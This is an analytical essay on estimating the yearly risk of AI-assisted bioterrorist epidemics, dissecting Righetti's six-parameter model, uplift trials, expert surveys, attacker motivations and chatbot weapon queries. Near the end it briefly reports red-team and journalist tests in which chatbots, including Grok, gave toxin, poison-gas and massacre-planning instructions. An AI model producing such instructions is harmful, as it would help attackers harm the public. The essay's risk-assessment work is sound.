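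When attempts come in waves, several can also provide no more information than one. If the two graduates belonged to the same wave, the record contains only one independent event, and the Poisson interval is 0.025 to 5.6 waves. At two attempts per wave, that is 0.05 to 11 attempts in thirty years, a 220-fold range instead of a thirtyfold one. With the same allowance for undercounting as before, the attempt rate for graduates could be anywhere from about 0.0003 to 0.17 per million. That range includes both Righetti's 0.03 and a rate a hundred times lower.

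## Adding AI uplift to the rate

To turn an attempt rate into a yearly risk, a forecaster has to know how many people are capable and how likely their attempts are to end in disaster. AI could change both. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024), a sceptical review, concluded that the language models of the time did not meaningfully raise the risk above what the internet already allowed. It also noted that the evidence did not yet include a detailed model linking access to biological information with harm across all the steps of an attack. Righetti's GovAI report provided such a model the following year.

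Righetti's model covers only lone actors who make a virus and cause an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. It leaves out chemical weapons, agents that don't spread between people, organised groups and states, so even if its figures are right, the total risk from misuse is higher. Righetti chose epidemics because of their scale. He cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019, and calculates that it would take ten non-contagious attacks a year, each killing 100 people, to cause 1,000 deaths a year.

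### Six parameters and three groups

The model is a longer version of the basic product:

deaths per year = *A* × *L* × *O* × *R* × *E* × *D*

*A* is the number of people who could afford to try, *L* is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory, and *O* is the share of those who could also deal with practical obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the police. Multiplying these three gives the capable population. *R* is the attempt rate, *E* is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and *D* is the average number of deaths if it does. Righetti estimates *A*, *L*, *O* and *R* separately for biology PhDs with laboratory experience, for science and engineering graduates, and for everyone else.

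For *A*, he starts with the 2,600 or so Americans who earn a relevant PhD each year. He counts the equivalent of 16 such year groups, assumes that 60% could afford the equipment, and multiplies by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world:

2,600 × 16 × 0.6 × 3.5 ≈ 87,000

He raises this to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates. Similar steps lead him to 20 million graduates and 200 million other people.

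*L* depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti assumes that of those who put in one month, 32% would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. In his survey, the median estimate of a graduate's chance of success is 0.8% after three months and 7% after a year. Averaged over everyone who starts, this comes to about 1%. The same method gives 11% for biology PhDs, but Righetti uses 20%, partly because an earlier panel of 12 experts had estimated 55 to 75% for highly skilled people. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that even a biology PhD would struggle with a virus outside their specialty, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online resources.

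For *O*, he lists four practical obstacles and assumes a 30% chance of failing at each, which gives a 0.7⁴, or about 24%, chance of overcoming all four. Someone who has already succeeded in the laboratory is probably more capable than average, so this estimate should be higher. He writes that he raised the figure for novices to 50%, but the table that follows uses 26%, and only 26% gives results close to his published ones. He uses 65% for PhDs.

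Righetti breaks *E* into a 40% chance that any known design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one that could, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which he rounds up to 20%. Unlike the other two, the first probability concerns a fact that is the same for every attacker. If no known design could cause an epidemic, making more attempts with those designs would not increase the risk of one.

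The estimate of *D* comes from natural pandemics. Righetti uses an average of 2.5 million deaths, with a 90% interval from 100,000 to 10 million. Much of any such average comes from the small chance of an enormous epidemic. Most of the sources he compares imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths, or 0.4 to 1.1 million excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million.

### The baseline by hand

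The table multiplies the central values for a world without AI help.

| | Biology PhDs | Graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try (*A*) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus (*L*) | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could overcome practical obstacles (*O*) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Capable people | 19,500 | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| Attempts per million capable people per year (*R*) | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
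| Expected attempts per year | 0.0059 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |

The attempts add up to 0.0079 a year, or about a 0.8% chance of an attempt each year. If each attempt has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.16%, close to Righetti's published 0.15%. Biology PhDs are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model, but they account for 74% of the attempts.

Righetti's figure of 89,000 capable people matches the hand calculation less well, since the table adds up to 123,500. Part of the gap arises because his summary gives *L* as 0.1% for people without a science degree, while a more detailed table gives 0.05%. Using 0.05% lowers the total to 97,500. The rest is probably because he ran 100,000 simulations with randomly drawn values and reported the median, which need not equal the product of the central values.

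Righetti's summary table also has a mislabelled row. It describes *O* as the share of people who would still be "caught or stopped", and gives 67% for PhDs and 33% for the other groups. The body of the report uses nearly the same numbers as success rates. Read literally, the label would mean that PhDs fail twice as often as novices. The mistake doesn't show up in the baseline, because fewer attempts by PhDs and more by everyone else cancel out, leaving a total of 0.83%. In the scenario with AI help, however, the literal reading gives a yearly risk of 2.4%, more than twice what Righetti reports.

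### The assumed AI help

Righetti defines his main AI scenario by two hypothetical test results. In the first test, 100 people with science or engineering degrees have three months and a generous budget to make a virus. Half have the best available AI systems, in versions that don't refuse dangerous questions, and the other half have only 2023-level AI and the internet. The better AI raises the share who succeed by 10 percentage points, from about 1% to 11%. In the second test, AI helps graduates write attack plans that judges appointed by the American national security community rate at 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

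Righetti therefore raises *L* for graduates to 11%. He also doubles it for PhDs, raises it tenfold for everyone else, and doubles the attempt rate of both groups without PhDs. He leaves *O* the same even though the AI helps with planning, because he expects the lower ability of the people who now get that far to offset this help.

| | Biology PhDs | Graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could make a virus (*L*) | 40% | 11% | 1% |
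| Capable people | 39,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 |
| Attempts per million capable people per year (*R*) | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Expected attempts per year | 0.0117 | 0.0343 | 0.0104 |

With AI uplift, the estimate is 0.056 attempts a year, or 5.6%, and the yearly risk is 1.1% (Righetti reports 1.05%). Graduates make 61% of the attempts and PhDs only 21%. The capable population grows ninefold but attempts grow only sevenfold, because most of the people added are in groups with lower attempt rates.

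The changes can also be made one at a time, to see how much of the increase comes from each.

| Change, added to those above it | Attempts per year | Yearly risk of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 2.4% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 2.9% | 0.59% |
| Everyone else's laboratory success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 3.4% | 0.68% |
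| Attempt rates double for both groups without PhDs | 5.6% | 1.13% |

The trial result accounts for about a third of the increase. The other two-thirds come from assumptions about people outside the trial and about how often people would try. A real trial with this result would therefore support a yearly risk of about 0.5%, and a forecaster would have to justify the rest separately.

Even inferring an 11% success rate for all graduates from the trial is doubtful. The trial would pay people to succeed and give them three months, but Righetti estimates that only 32% of those who start such a project would last that long. If everyone who lasted three months had an 11% chance and nobody else succeeded, the overall rate for graduates would be about 3.5%, and their expected attempts would fall from 3.4% to 1.1% a year. That is probably too low, since some would work for longer than three months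 and do better, and people might give up less easily if an AI system were helping them progress. But 11% still looks high for people who aren't paid to succeed.

The sevenfold increase also depends on the assumption that PhDs make attempts ten times as often as graduates. If PhDs had the graduates' baseline rate, attempts would start at 0.27% a year and rise to 4.6%, a 17-fold increase. When experts try less often, the baseline is lower, so giving novices expert skills has a larger relative effect. Reviewers of the model disagreed about this assumption. Four thought that people with technical degrees are less likely to turn to violence, and two argued the opposite.

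### Ranges, deaths and reviewers

Righetti's 90% interval for the yearly risk runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI help and from 0.15% to 12.75% with it. Both risks depend on the same unknown attempt rates, so if the true rates are low, both risks are low. The substantial overlap between the intervals therefore doesn't mean that AI might make no difference. If all the estimated rates are ten times too high, as the historical cases would allow, AI help still raises the risk sevenfold, from 0.016% to 0.11%.

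Most of the spread comes from the attempt rate, *R*. For biology PhDs, Righetti's intervals span a factor of 100 for *R*, 10 each for *A* and *L*, and 2.5 for *O*. If these uncertainties are independent, *R* accounts for about 65% of the combined variance on a logarithmic scale. The expected number of attempts by PhDs then varies about 300-fold, which matches his interval of 0.02% to 6% a year. Better laboratory trials would narrow *L* but leave most of this uncertainty.

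Righetti's interval for the total baseline risk spans a factor of 70, much less than his interval for PhDs alone. This suggests that his simulations draw the rates for the three groups independently, so that a high value for one often coincides with a low value for another. But all three estimates rely on the same sparse record, so if Righetti has overestimated how often graduates try, he has probably overestimated it for PhDs too. The interval for the total should therefore be wider.

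Righetti's central figures appear to be medians, but the probability of an epidemic next year is the average of the possible yearly risks, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, if a forecaster thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3%, the probability is 1.55%. Righetti's uncertainty has a long tail of high values, so his averages are well above his medians. If his intervals are roughly lognormal, the averages are about 0.35% without AI help and 2.6% with it. Someone who needs a single probability should use these averages, although they depend heavily on the extreme values that he knows least about.

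The death estimates have the same problem. Righetti reports 2,000 expected deaths a year at baseline (interval 146 to 35,000) and 14,000 with AI help (interval about 1,200 to 305,000). At $8.75 million per life, the 12,000 additional deaths are worth about $100 billion a year. But 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750, so the 2,000 must also be a median. On the same lognormal assumption, the averages are about 8,000 at baseline and 58,000 with AI help.

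In a further scenario, AI also helps find new viruses that could cause an epidemic. Righetti raises *E* to 30% and *D* to 10 million, and reports a yearly risk of 1.3% and 52,000 deaths. The risk is only slightly higher than in the first AI scenario, but there are nearly four times as many deaths, so the yearly risk alone does not reflect most of the difference.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Their median estimate of the yearly risk was 0.1% without AI help and 0.6% with it, and their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The experts' median risk alone rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. They expected AI to raise the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000, a much smaller increase than Righetti's. One reviewer did not expect an AI to solve the technical problems for a lone actor, while another thought its effect might be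 stronger than others believed.

These medians are weaker support than they look. The reviewers read Righetti's draft and his reasoning before giving their own numbers, which probably pulled their estimates towards his. Some of their individual intervals don't overlap, so the close agreement between the medians hides incompatible views among the reviewers.

### A survey that did not start from the model

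The larger survey of experts and forecasters avoids this problem because its participants did not see Righetti's estimates. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how likely this would be if AI systems had reached various capabilities. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% a year if AI systems had several of these capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

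Leading models have since outscored expert virologists on a test of this kind, so part of that condition has been met. That doesn't mean the risk is now 1.5%, because the experts were judging what such a score would imply about AI in general, and they may have expected a system with that score to be more useful in a laboratory than today's systems are.

Righetti uses the survey to check his own figures, and says he didn't know its baseline result when he made his estimate. On the question closest to his main scenario, participants' estimates rose from 0.3% to about 2%, compared with his rise from 0.15% to 1.05%. The agreement is encouraging, but the two forecasts cover different events, because the survey includes laboratory accidents and its question about human-caused epidemics is not limited to lone actors. The difference in death thresholds matters less, because Righetti's interval for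 *D* implies that about 95% of the epidemics he models would kill more than 100,000 people.

The causes that Righetti leaves out also make it hard to compare the increases. Suppose half of the median expert's 0.3% came from accidents, and AI had no effect on those. The figure for deliberate epidemics would then have to rise ninefold, from 0.15% to 1.35%, for the total to rise fivefold to 1.5%.

Some of the agreement may also come from shared assumptions, because the survey's respondents probably didn't have much better records of attempts than Righetti.

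### Whether anyone has observed the uplift

Righetti's main scenario describes future systems, and the closest real test is Active Site's randomised trial of 153 novices in mid-2025. Hong and colleagues report that 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. These percentages fit four of 77 people and five of 76, so one more success in the AI group would have nearly closed the gap.

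These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm from AI. A standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet to 7 in favour of AI. That excludes the 10-point gain assumed in Righetti's scenario, at least for those models and tasks.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the individual tasks, which provide more information than nine completions. Their statistical model estimated an uplift of 1.4 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI probably helped a little, but the interval includes no help. If people needed to succeed at several tasks in a row, small gains could multiply. A 1.4-fold gain on each of three tasks would make someone 2.7 times as likely to complete all three (1.4³ ≈ 2.7). The completion rates show no sign of this, though nine successes are too few to tell.

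If a 1.4-fold uplift applied to everyone in the model except PhDs, the yearly risk would rise by a tenth, from 0.16% to about 0.175%. With a 2.62-fold uplift, the top of the interval, it would rise by about 40%. The effect is small because PhDs make most of the baseline attempts, and this calculation assumes AI doesn't help them. A trial with novices can't test that assumption. If PhDs also gained a 1.4-fold uplift, the risk would rise by 40%.

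Forecasters who saw the trial's results told the Forecasting Research Institute that they would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future repeat found a fivefold uplift. Multiplying *L* by five for graduates and everyone else in Righetti's model, and changing nothing else, has almost exactly the same effect, raising attempts from 0.8% to 1.6% a year. The match may be partly luck, since the forecasters were thinking about more than lone actors. Even so, both results suggest that a large uplift for novices can increase overall risk by much less.

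Computer-based tests have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study by teams from SecureBio and Scale AI, found that AI systems could enable people with limited biology training to perform as well as experts or better. The study presents this as evidence that a general-purpose model can now supply expertise whose absence used to be a natural barrier. However, its tasks involved no laboratory work, so they don't directly measure *L*, the chance of making a virus that works.

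The two studies are compatible if hands-on skill is now the main obstacle for novices. The laboratory trial may also come out differently with newer systems. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the uplift that Righetti assumes remains unobserved. A forecaster in October 2026 has to choose a value of *L* between a trial result that is more than a year out of date and an unconfirmed scenario. For graduates, *L* could be anywhere from slightly above 1% to 11%, and the yearly risk could be from 0.16% to about 1.1% before any allowance for uncertain attempt rates.

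### Formulas without a number of attackers

Other researchers have stopped short of putting numbers into such a formula. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose common thresholds that outsiders could use to check companies' claims about dangerous capabilities. For each way of misusing an AI system, they define expected harm as

*N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attack attempts a year, *P* the chance that one succeeds and *h* the harm if it does. For cyberattacks they fill in the formula, starting from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of damage a year. For biology they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support a numerical threshold, and use the formula to identify what evidence is missing.

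Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range instead of a clear threshold. Righetti's range of 0.15% to 12.75% supports their caution, because a regulator who wanted to act only above 1% a year could not tell from it whether to act.

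But a company still has to decide whether to release a system, and if it leaves *N* out, it will probably go by capability alone, which Raman and colleagues themselves call an imperfect proxy for risk. Estimating only the relative increase avoids this problem when there is one kind of attacker and AI doesn't change *N*, because *N* cancels out, but it doesn't work when there are several kinds. In Righetti's model, the capable population grows ninefold, but attempts grow only 4.3-fold if attempt rates stay the same. Counting capable people without considering how often each group tries would overstate the increase by a factor of about two.

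Anterola and colleagues account for how a company releases its AI system, which Righetti's main figures do not. They multiply the additional harm from AI by 1 for public access through the company's own service, by less than 1 for restricted access, and potentially by more than 1 if anyone can download and modify the model. For the 1.05% figure, Righetti assumes no safeguards beyond those that exist without AI. If restrictions removed four-fifths of the additional risk (an invented figure), the yearly risk with AI help would be about 0.33%.

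Leaving out the number of attackers also hides how capability and attempts multiply each other. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

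## Whether easier means produce more attempts

Righetti estimated his attempt rates from decades in which hardly anyone could make a virus. If AI makes this much easier, those rates may no longer hold. Some people who now do nothing might attempt an attack, others might choose a disease over a gun, and publicity about AI and biology might give the idea to people who had never considered it. But the rates might change very little if attempts were rare because few people want to kill on that scale, rather than because making a virus was hard.

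### Why the rate might stay low

In the 1970s Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at the RAND Corporation, argued that terrorists want a large audience rather than a high death toll. He had in mind groups that hijacked aircraft and took hostages to win publicity or concessions. Killing thousands would have driven away sympathisers, split their own members and provoked a crackdown. If he was right, most terrorists have little use for a deadlier weapon, because they already kill fewer people than they could.

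Jenkins later revised this view. The worst attacks of the 1970s killed tens of people and those of the 1980s killed hundreds, and after September 2001 he wrote that many terrorists now wanted a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead. The willingness to kill on a large scale seems to have grown within about 25 years, and the hijackers of 2001 acted on it without an advanced weapon. An estimate that assumes a constant attempt rate therefore has to include a reason why the rate would stop changing now.

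A contagious weapon would also threaten the communities that groups such as al-Qaeda and the Islamic State claim to defend. But Righetti models only attackers who act alone, and he notes that they have fewer allies to lose and may be more willing to kill indiscriminately.

Terrorists can also achieve most of what they want with guns and bombs, which take much less work. Groups of nearly every ideology have considered biological weapons, according to War on the Rocks, but few have used them. This is probably due in part to reluctance to try anything difficult and unproven. Righetti, citing the 9/11 Commission's report, notes that al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan to use several aircraft at once because of its scale and complexity. They went ahead anyway, and he adds that an unprecedented weapon might appeal to some attackers because it would shock people more.

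Few members of extremist movements carry out attacks, even when they have easy means to do so. Any American who wants to kill for a cause can get a gun or a car, so difficulty can't be what holds most extremists back. Righetti drew on such movements for his belief-based estimate, whose median was a twentieth of the attempt rate he uses for people without a science degree. Because that estimate is based on people with easy means, it is closer to a forecast for a world where viruses are an easy means of attack than for the present one. It could still be too low, because someone who thinks humanity should end may not behave like a supporter of violent jihad.

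### People who want everyone dead

Records of past attacks may miss people who would want to kill everyone but have no use for today's weapons. Suppose a man believes that animals and ecosystems would be better off without humans, or that ending all human life would prevent more suffering than it caused. Killing ten people, or even ten thousand, would add grief without advancing his goal, so he has no reason to carry out a small attack and may think it wrong. If one person could some day kill everyone, he would have a reason to begin, and the attempt rate could jump to a level that no historical count would have predicted. Such a person might also be unusually dangerous, because a belief reached by careful reasoning could sustain years of patient, secret work.

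Researchers call the wish to kill everyone omnicidal. Righetti cites a 2018 paper by the philosopher Émile Torres as evidence that some online communities discuss using pathogens and accept the collateral deaths. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, describe three ideologies that could lead a group to want human extinction or the collapse of civilisation:

- Cathartic utopianism is the belief that a corrupt world must end so that a better one can replace it. Aum held a version of it. Most believers wait for the end to come, and only those who think they must bring it about are a danger.
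- Extreme environmentalism holds that humanity, or at least civilisation, must go so that the rest of nature can survive. In 1989 the *Earth First! Journal* printed an appeal for research on a virus that would eliminate only humans.
- Strong negative utilitarianism makes the reduction of suffering the overriding moral aim, which could make ending all human life look like an act of kindness. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted it.

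A magazine appeal takes no sustained effort, so it falls well short of intent as defined here. Many of these people also want some survivors. The founders of R.I.S.E. planned to repopulate the earth, and Kaczynski would have been satisfied with the end of industrial society. Their wish for survivors matters little for a forecast of epidemics, because a plan to spare a chosen few would still kill nearly everyone else.

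With eight billion people in the world, Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful will decide to exterminate humanity. They are reassured that one person would find this much harder than a group would, and that few ideologies could unite a group around it. An AI system that replaced some of the collaborators would make this less reassuring. In Righetti's scenario with AI help, 981,000 people, or about one in 8,000, could make and use a known virus. But if having that skill is unrelated to wanting extinction, we should expect only one capable person among every 8,000 who want extinction, so a handful would probably include none. Even a capable person would be very unlikely to kill everyone with a known virus.

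The hidden reserve therefore adds much to the risk only if thousands of people want mass casualties, if skilled people are unusually likely to want them, or if AI spreads the ability to cause them much more widely than Righetti assumes. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists could in theory cause existential harm but are extremely unlikely to do so in the near to medium term.

Critics of the argument also doubt that anyone could design a disease that kills everybody. Some of its defenders reply that they can't fully explain their reasons without helping an attacker. That may be responsible, but outsiders then have to choose which experts to trust. Another objection is that people who would risk millions of deaths for power or revenge are probably more numerous, and better funded, than people who want to kill everyone. This makes the risk of extinction a poor measure of the danger,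 but it doesn't make an epidemic less likely.

The number of omnicidal people who could carry out an attack also depends on how much organisation it needs. There may be none if it takes a large institution, and very few if it takes a small, disciplined group. The number becomes alarming only if one person can succeed without much help.

A reserve of people waiting for better means would not be completely hidden. In 1972, the founders of R.I.S.E. went ahead because they wrongly thought that what they had would work. People who want nearly everyone dead will sometimes overestimate their chances like this, recruit the wrong person or write down their plans. The small number of known cases is therefore some evidence that there aren't many such people, though it is weak evidence about the most careful ones.

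### Would a mass shooter switch?

People who already kill strangers are easier to count. Transformer asks whether the average American mass shooter would use a biological weapon instead of bullets if he could, and Amodei expects a substantial number of such people would turn to more destructive methods.

Arithmetic limits how much this could add in Righetti's scenario. Americans commit about 0.015 public mass shootings per million adults a year. With AI help, the central values in the model imply about 1.13 million capable people worldwide. If they committed public mass shootings at the American rate, there would be

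1.13 × 0.015 ≈ 0.017 shootings a year

among them. Even if every one of those shooters chose a virus instead, they would make less than a third as many attempts as the 0.056 a year that the model already includes.

Substitution matters much more if AI makes almost everyone capable. Among all 220 million people in the model, the same rate gives 3.3 shootings a year. If one shooter in thirty switched, that would be 0.11 attempts a year, about twice the model's total.

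Most shooters probably wouldn't switch even then. A shooting takes much less preparation than the months of work a virus would require, its effect is immediate, and the attacker can choose the victims and be seen killing them. A virus would suit someone who wants the largest possible death toll, but not someone with a grudge against a school or a former employer, because it would kill people he never meets.

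### Methods that became easy or familiar

Cartel drones show how quickly violent people can adopt a new method. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite counts of drone attacks by cartels in Mexico:

| Period | Drone attacks |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 |
| 2021 | 107 |
| 2022 | 233 |
| First half of 2023 | 260 |

If the second half of 2023 matched the first, the yearly number rose about a hundredfold in three years, and a forecast for 2023 based on the 2020 rate would have been far too low.

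However, the cartels already had money and enemies, and were already killing people. Drones gave them another way to do it, and the counts don't show whether total violence rose or drones partly replaced guns. A few organisations can also launch hundreds of drones, so hundreds of attacks don't represent hundreds of separate decisions to take up violence. The case is good evidence that a method can spread very fast once many violent people find it useful. The dispute is over whether a comparable number of people would find an epidemic useful.

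Vehicle attacks show that a method can spread without becoming easier. Cars and lorries had been available for decades when a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice in July 2016, killing 86 people. Within little more than a year of that attack, others had used vehicles in Berlin, London, Stockholm and Barcelona. Islamic State propaganda had encouraged such attacks, and each one showed the next attacker that the method could work. A single widely reported attempt to start an epidemic might likewise prompt others, even if it failed.

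Research on mass shootings gives some idea of how large a copycat effect might be. Sherry Towers and colleagues estimated in 2015 that each mass killing with firearms in the United States led to at least 0.3 more, with the heightened risk lasting about 13 days. If each of those also inspires 0.3 more, and so on, the total is

1 ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.4

times what it would be without imitation. The finding is contested: Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek found in 2018 that chance could explain the clustering of American mass killings between 2006 and 2013. An effect that fades within two weeks also suits shootings better than a project that takes months. Still, if imitation raised epidemic attempts by a similar proportion, the increase would be smaller than the doubling Righetti assumes.

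COVID-19 showed the whole world how destructive a contagious disease can be, and some analysts expected terrorists to take notice. Intelligent Insurer's *COVID-19 may lead to resurgence in biological terrorism* reported such a warning from Cranfield University and Pool Re, a British terrorism reinsurer. But RAND's *Implications of the Pandemic for Terrorist Interest in Biological Weapons* judged that the Islamic State and al-Qaeda were unlikely to pursue biological weapons, given the difficulties and the easier alternatives. Righetti reads the evidence as showing no apparent increase in these weapons' salience to either group. START's event database shows no surge in those years either.

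The pandemic suggests that publicity alone doesn't create jihadist interest in biological weapons, but it doesn't show what would happen if viruses became easy to make. It also gave groups with followers to protect a vivid reason to avoid contagious weapons, because the disease spread through every community, though that same spread would appeal to someone who wants everyone dead.

### More attempts or better ones

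To assess how AI might affect catastrophic terrorism, Kempkey and colleagues split expected harm into the attempt rate, the success rate and the severity of a successful attack. They judge it a "realistic possibility" that AI-assisted planning will raise the attempt rate in the near term, and "likely or probable" that it will do so as AI advances. They give the same ratings for the success rate. On the British intelligence scale they use, those phrases mean roughly 40 to 50% and 55 to 75%. These are probabilities that a rate will rise, not estimates of how much, so they can't replace Righetti's factor of two.

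They reason differently about fighters who learn skills in war zones. For this group, they think a rise in success is highly likely as AI advances but a rise in attempts is unlikely, because training improves execution without changing motivation. By contrast, they expect AI advice to raise attempts, mainly because it enlarges the pool of capable actors. Righetti's model already includes those people in the capable population, so total attempts rise even if each capable person is no more likely to try. A forecaster who raised both the capable population and the attempt rate based on this paper would count the same effect twice.

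The paper's historical evidence has a similar limitation. Bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks, which Kempkey and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of carrying such attacks out. This suggests that information alone changes little. But if execution stayed difficult, the manuals never made sophisticated attacks easy, so we can't infer from their history how many people would try if something did.

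They also explain why AI might have more effect than a manual. A manual can't answer follow-up questions, and a human adviser might be an informant. Someone who can get advice in private has one less reason to give up. Kempkey and colleagues point to several attacks and plots in 2025 whose planners used AI, but find limited evidence that AI made the outcomes much worse than older methods would have.

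### How much the risk depends on the attempt rate

In Righetti's scenario with AI help, biology PhDs make about 0.0117 attempts a year. Graduates and everyone else would together make 0.0224 if they kept their old attempt rates. If AI multiplies the rates of those two groups by *m*, and each attempt has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, then

yearly risk ≈ 0.2 × (0.0117 + 0.0224*m*)

| Change in the attempt rate of people without biology PhDs | Attempts per year | Yearly risk of an epidemic |
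|---|---|---|
| None (*m* = 1) | 0.034 | 0.7% |
| Doubles, as Righetti assumes (*m* = 2) | 0.056 | 1.1% |
| Fivefold (*m* = 5) | 0.124 | 2.5% |
| Tenfold (*m* = 10) | 0.235 | 4.7% |

Righetti doubles the rate because more people might try if they knew that AI greatly improved their chances. An increase is plausible, but its size is a judgement. A tenfold rise would bring graduates to 0.3 attempts per million a year, the rate he gives biology PhDs. That is conceivable, because a capable AI system could give graduates much of the knowledge and the prospect of success that he thinks make PhDs more likely to try.

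He suggests that later work could link the chance of success to the attempt rate formally, and his own figures allow a rough version. Without AI, PhDs are 20 times as likely as graduates to succeed in the laboratory and ten times as likely to try. If the difference in success explains the whole difference in attempts, and the relationship is a simple power law, the attempt rate is proportional to

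*L*^0.77

where *L* is the chance of laboratory success, because 20^0.77 ≈ 10. AI help raises *L* elevenfold for graduates, tenfold for everyone else and twofold for PhDs. Their attempt rates would then rise by factors of about 6.3, 5.9 and 1.7, giving 0.16 attempts a year and a yearly risk of 3.2%. This is probably too high, because PhDs may try more often for reasons that AI wouldn't give to other people. It does suggest that if expected success matters as much as Righetti's reasoning implies, doubling the rate is a cautious choice.

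The historical cases suggest, however, that the starting rate for graduates is nearer 0.003 than 0.03. If so, a tenfold rise would only bring it to the rate Righetti uses before AI has any effect. If all his starting rates are ten times too high, and AI then raises the rates of people without biology PhDs tenfold, the yearly risk is about 0.5%. Someone who defends 0.03 by pointing to people who would try if they could has already counted part of the hidden reserve, and risks counting that part twice by adding the reserve again.

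People's beliefs about AI may also change before AI changes what they can do. Someone who wrongly thinks a chatbot can guide him through the work may start a project he can't finish. Such attempts would lead to more arrests and failures but few additional epidemics. A forecaster who applied the higher attempt rate to capable people would therefore overestimate the risk.

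## What requests to chatbots show about intent

Police records mostly begin when somebody intervenes, so they miss people who consider an attack and go no further. Some of those people may ask a chatbot for help, and the company that runs it can see what they ask. Antena 3's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of a July 2026 Wall Street Journal article, reports that after OpenAI improved ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users around the world asked it how to make and use biological weapons and poisons. By OpenAI's statistics, most of the requests were about poisons. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not alert the authorities, and no US federal law required it to.

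A few of the requests are public. Early in 2026, according to Mediafax, some users asked how to spread pathogens, and one wanted to make measles resistant to the vaccine. Another asked how to make ricin and spoke of killing their parents. That user may really have wanted to kill two particular people, but even a sincere request of this kind is not evidence of mass-casualty intent.

OpenAI responded that it trains its models to refuse requests for help harming people, and that it reports conversations to the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk (reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*). The company presumably decided that none of these users met that standard. On 30 October 2026 it announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons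 Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown, so the referrals could all concern shootings and threats to individuals.

### A few hundred users in a billion

Roughly a billion people use ChatGPT. If 300 of them asked about these weapons in a year, the rate would be 0.3 per million person-years. But "hundreds" could also mean 900, and accounts of the article don't make clear whether the users asked over one summer or over most of a year. If 300 people asked within three months and others kept asking at the same pace, the rate would be 1.2 per million person-years.

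Even 0.3 is high next to most attempt rates inferred from history. It equals Righetti's central rate for biology PhDs, and is ten times his rate for other science graduates and thirty times his rate for everyone else. Since most of the requests were about poisons, START's count of CBRN events of every kind may be a fairer comparison. Its 593 events in 35 years, among an average of about five billion adults, come to

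593 ÷ (35 × 5,000 million) ≈ 0.0034 per million person-years

so people asked ChatGPT about such weapons roughly a hundred times as often as they appeared in START's records. Even an undercount as large as the one some experts suspect for ricin, about thirtyfold, would leave a threefold gap.

The historical rates could still be right despite this gap, because asking a question takes a minute, while an attempt takes sustained practical work. The requests are more useful as a check on very high estimates, such as the many survey answers of 100 attempts per million people, which imply 2,000 attempts a year by science and engineering graduates alone. That is more than twice the largest number that "hundreds" can mean, and the "hundreds" include users of every background who asked about any poison. The survey answers could be right only if most of the people making attempts avoided ChatGPT, asked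 questions that looked innocent, or escaped notice in some other way, which is possible but a lot to assume.

The requests don't establish a minimum number of users who intended harm, because all of them could have come from people who were curious or testing the system. Users put similar questions to Claude, Gemini and Grok, and Mediafax reported that people familiar with those exchanges said it was unclear whether the users were really trying to make weapons or were testing what the chatbots would do.

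### Who asks, and whom the companies notice

Many people have good reasons to ask a chatbot dangerous questions. AI companies hire scientists to do it as a test. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes how an unreleased chatbot told David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist testing it for one such company, how to plan a massacre. Journalists also run tests. Inc. mentions an investigation in which the British radio station LBC got xAI's Grok to give instructions for making a toxin and two poison gases. Novelists, students and people who have just watched a frightening film ask too, and nobody has published an estimate of what share of dangerous questions comes from them.

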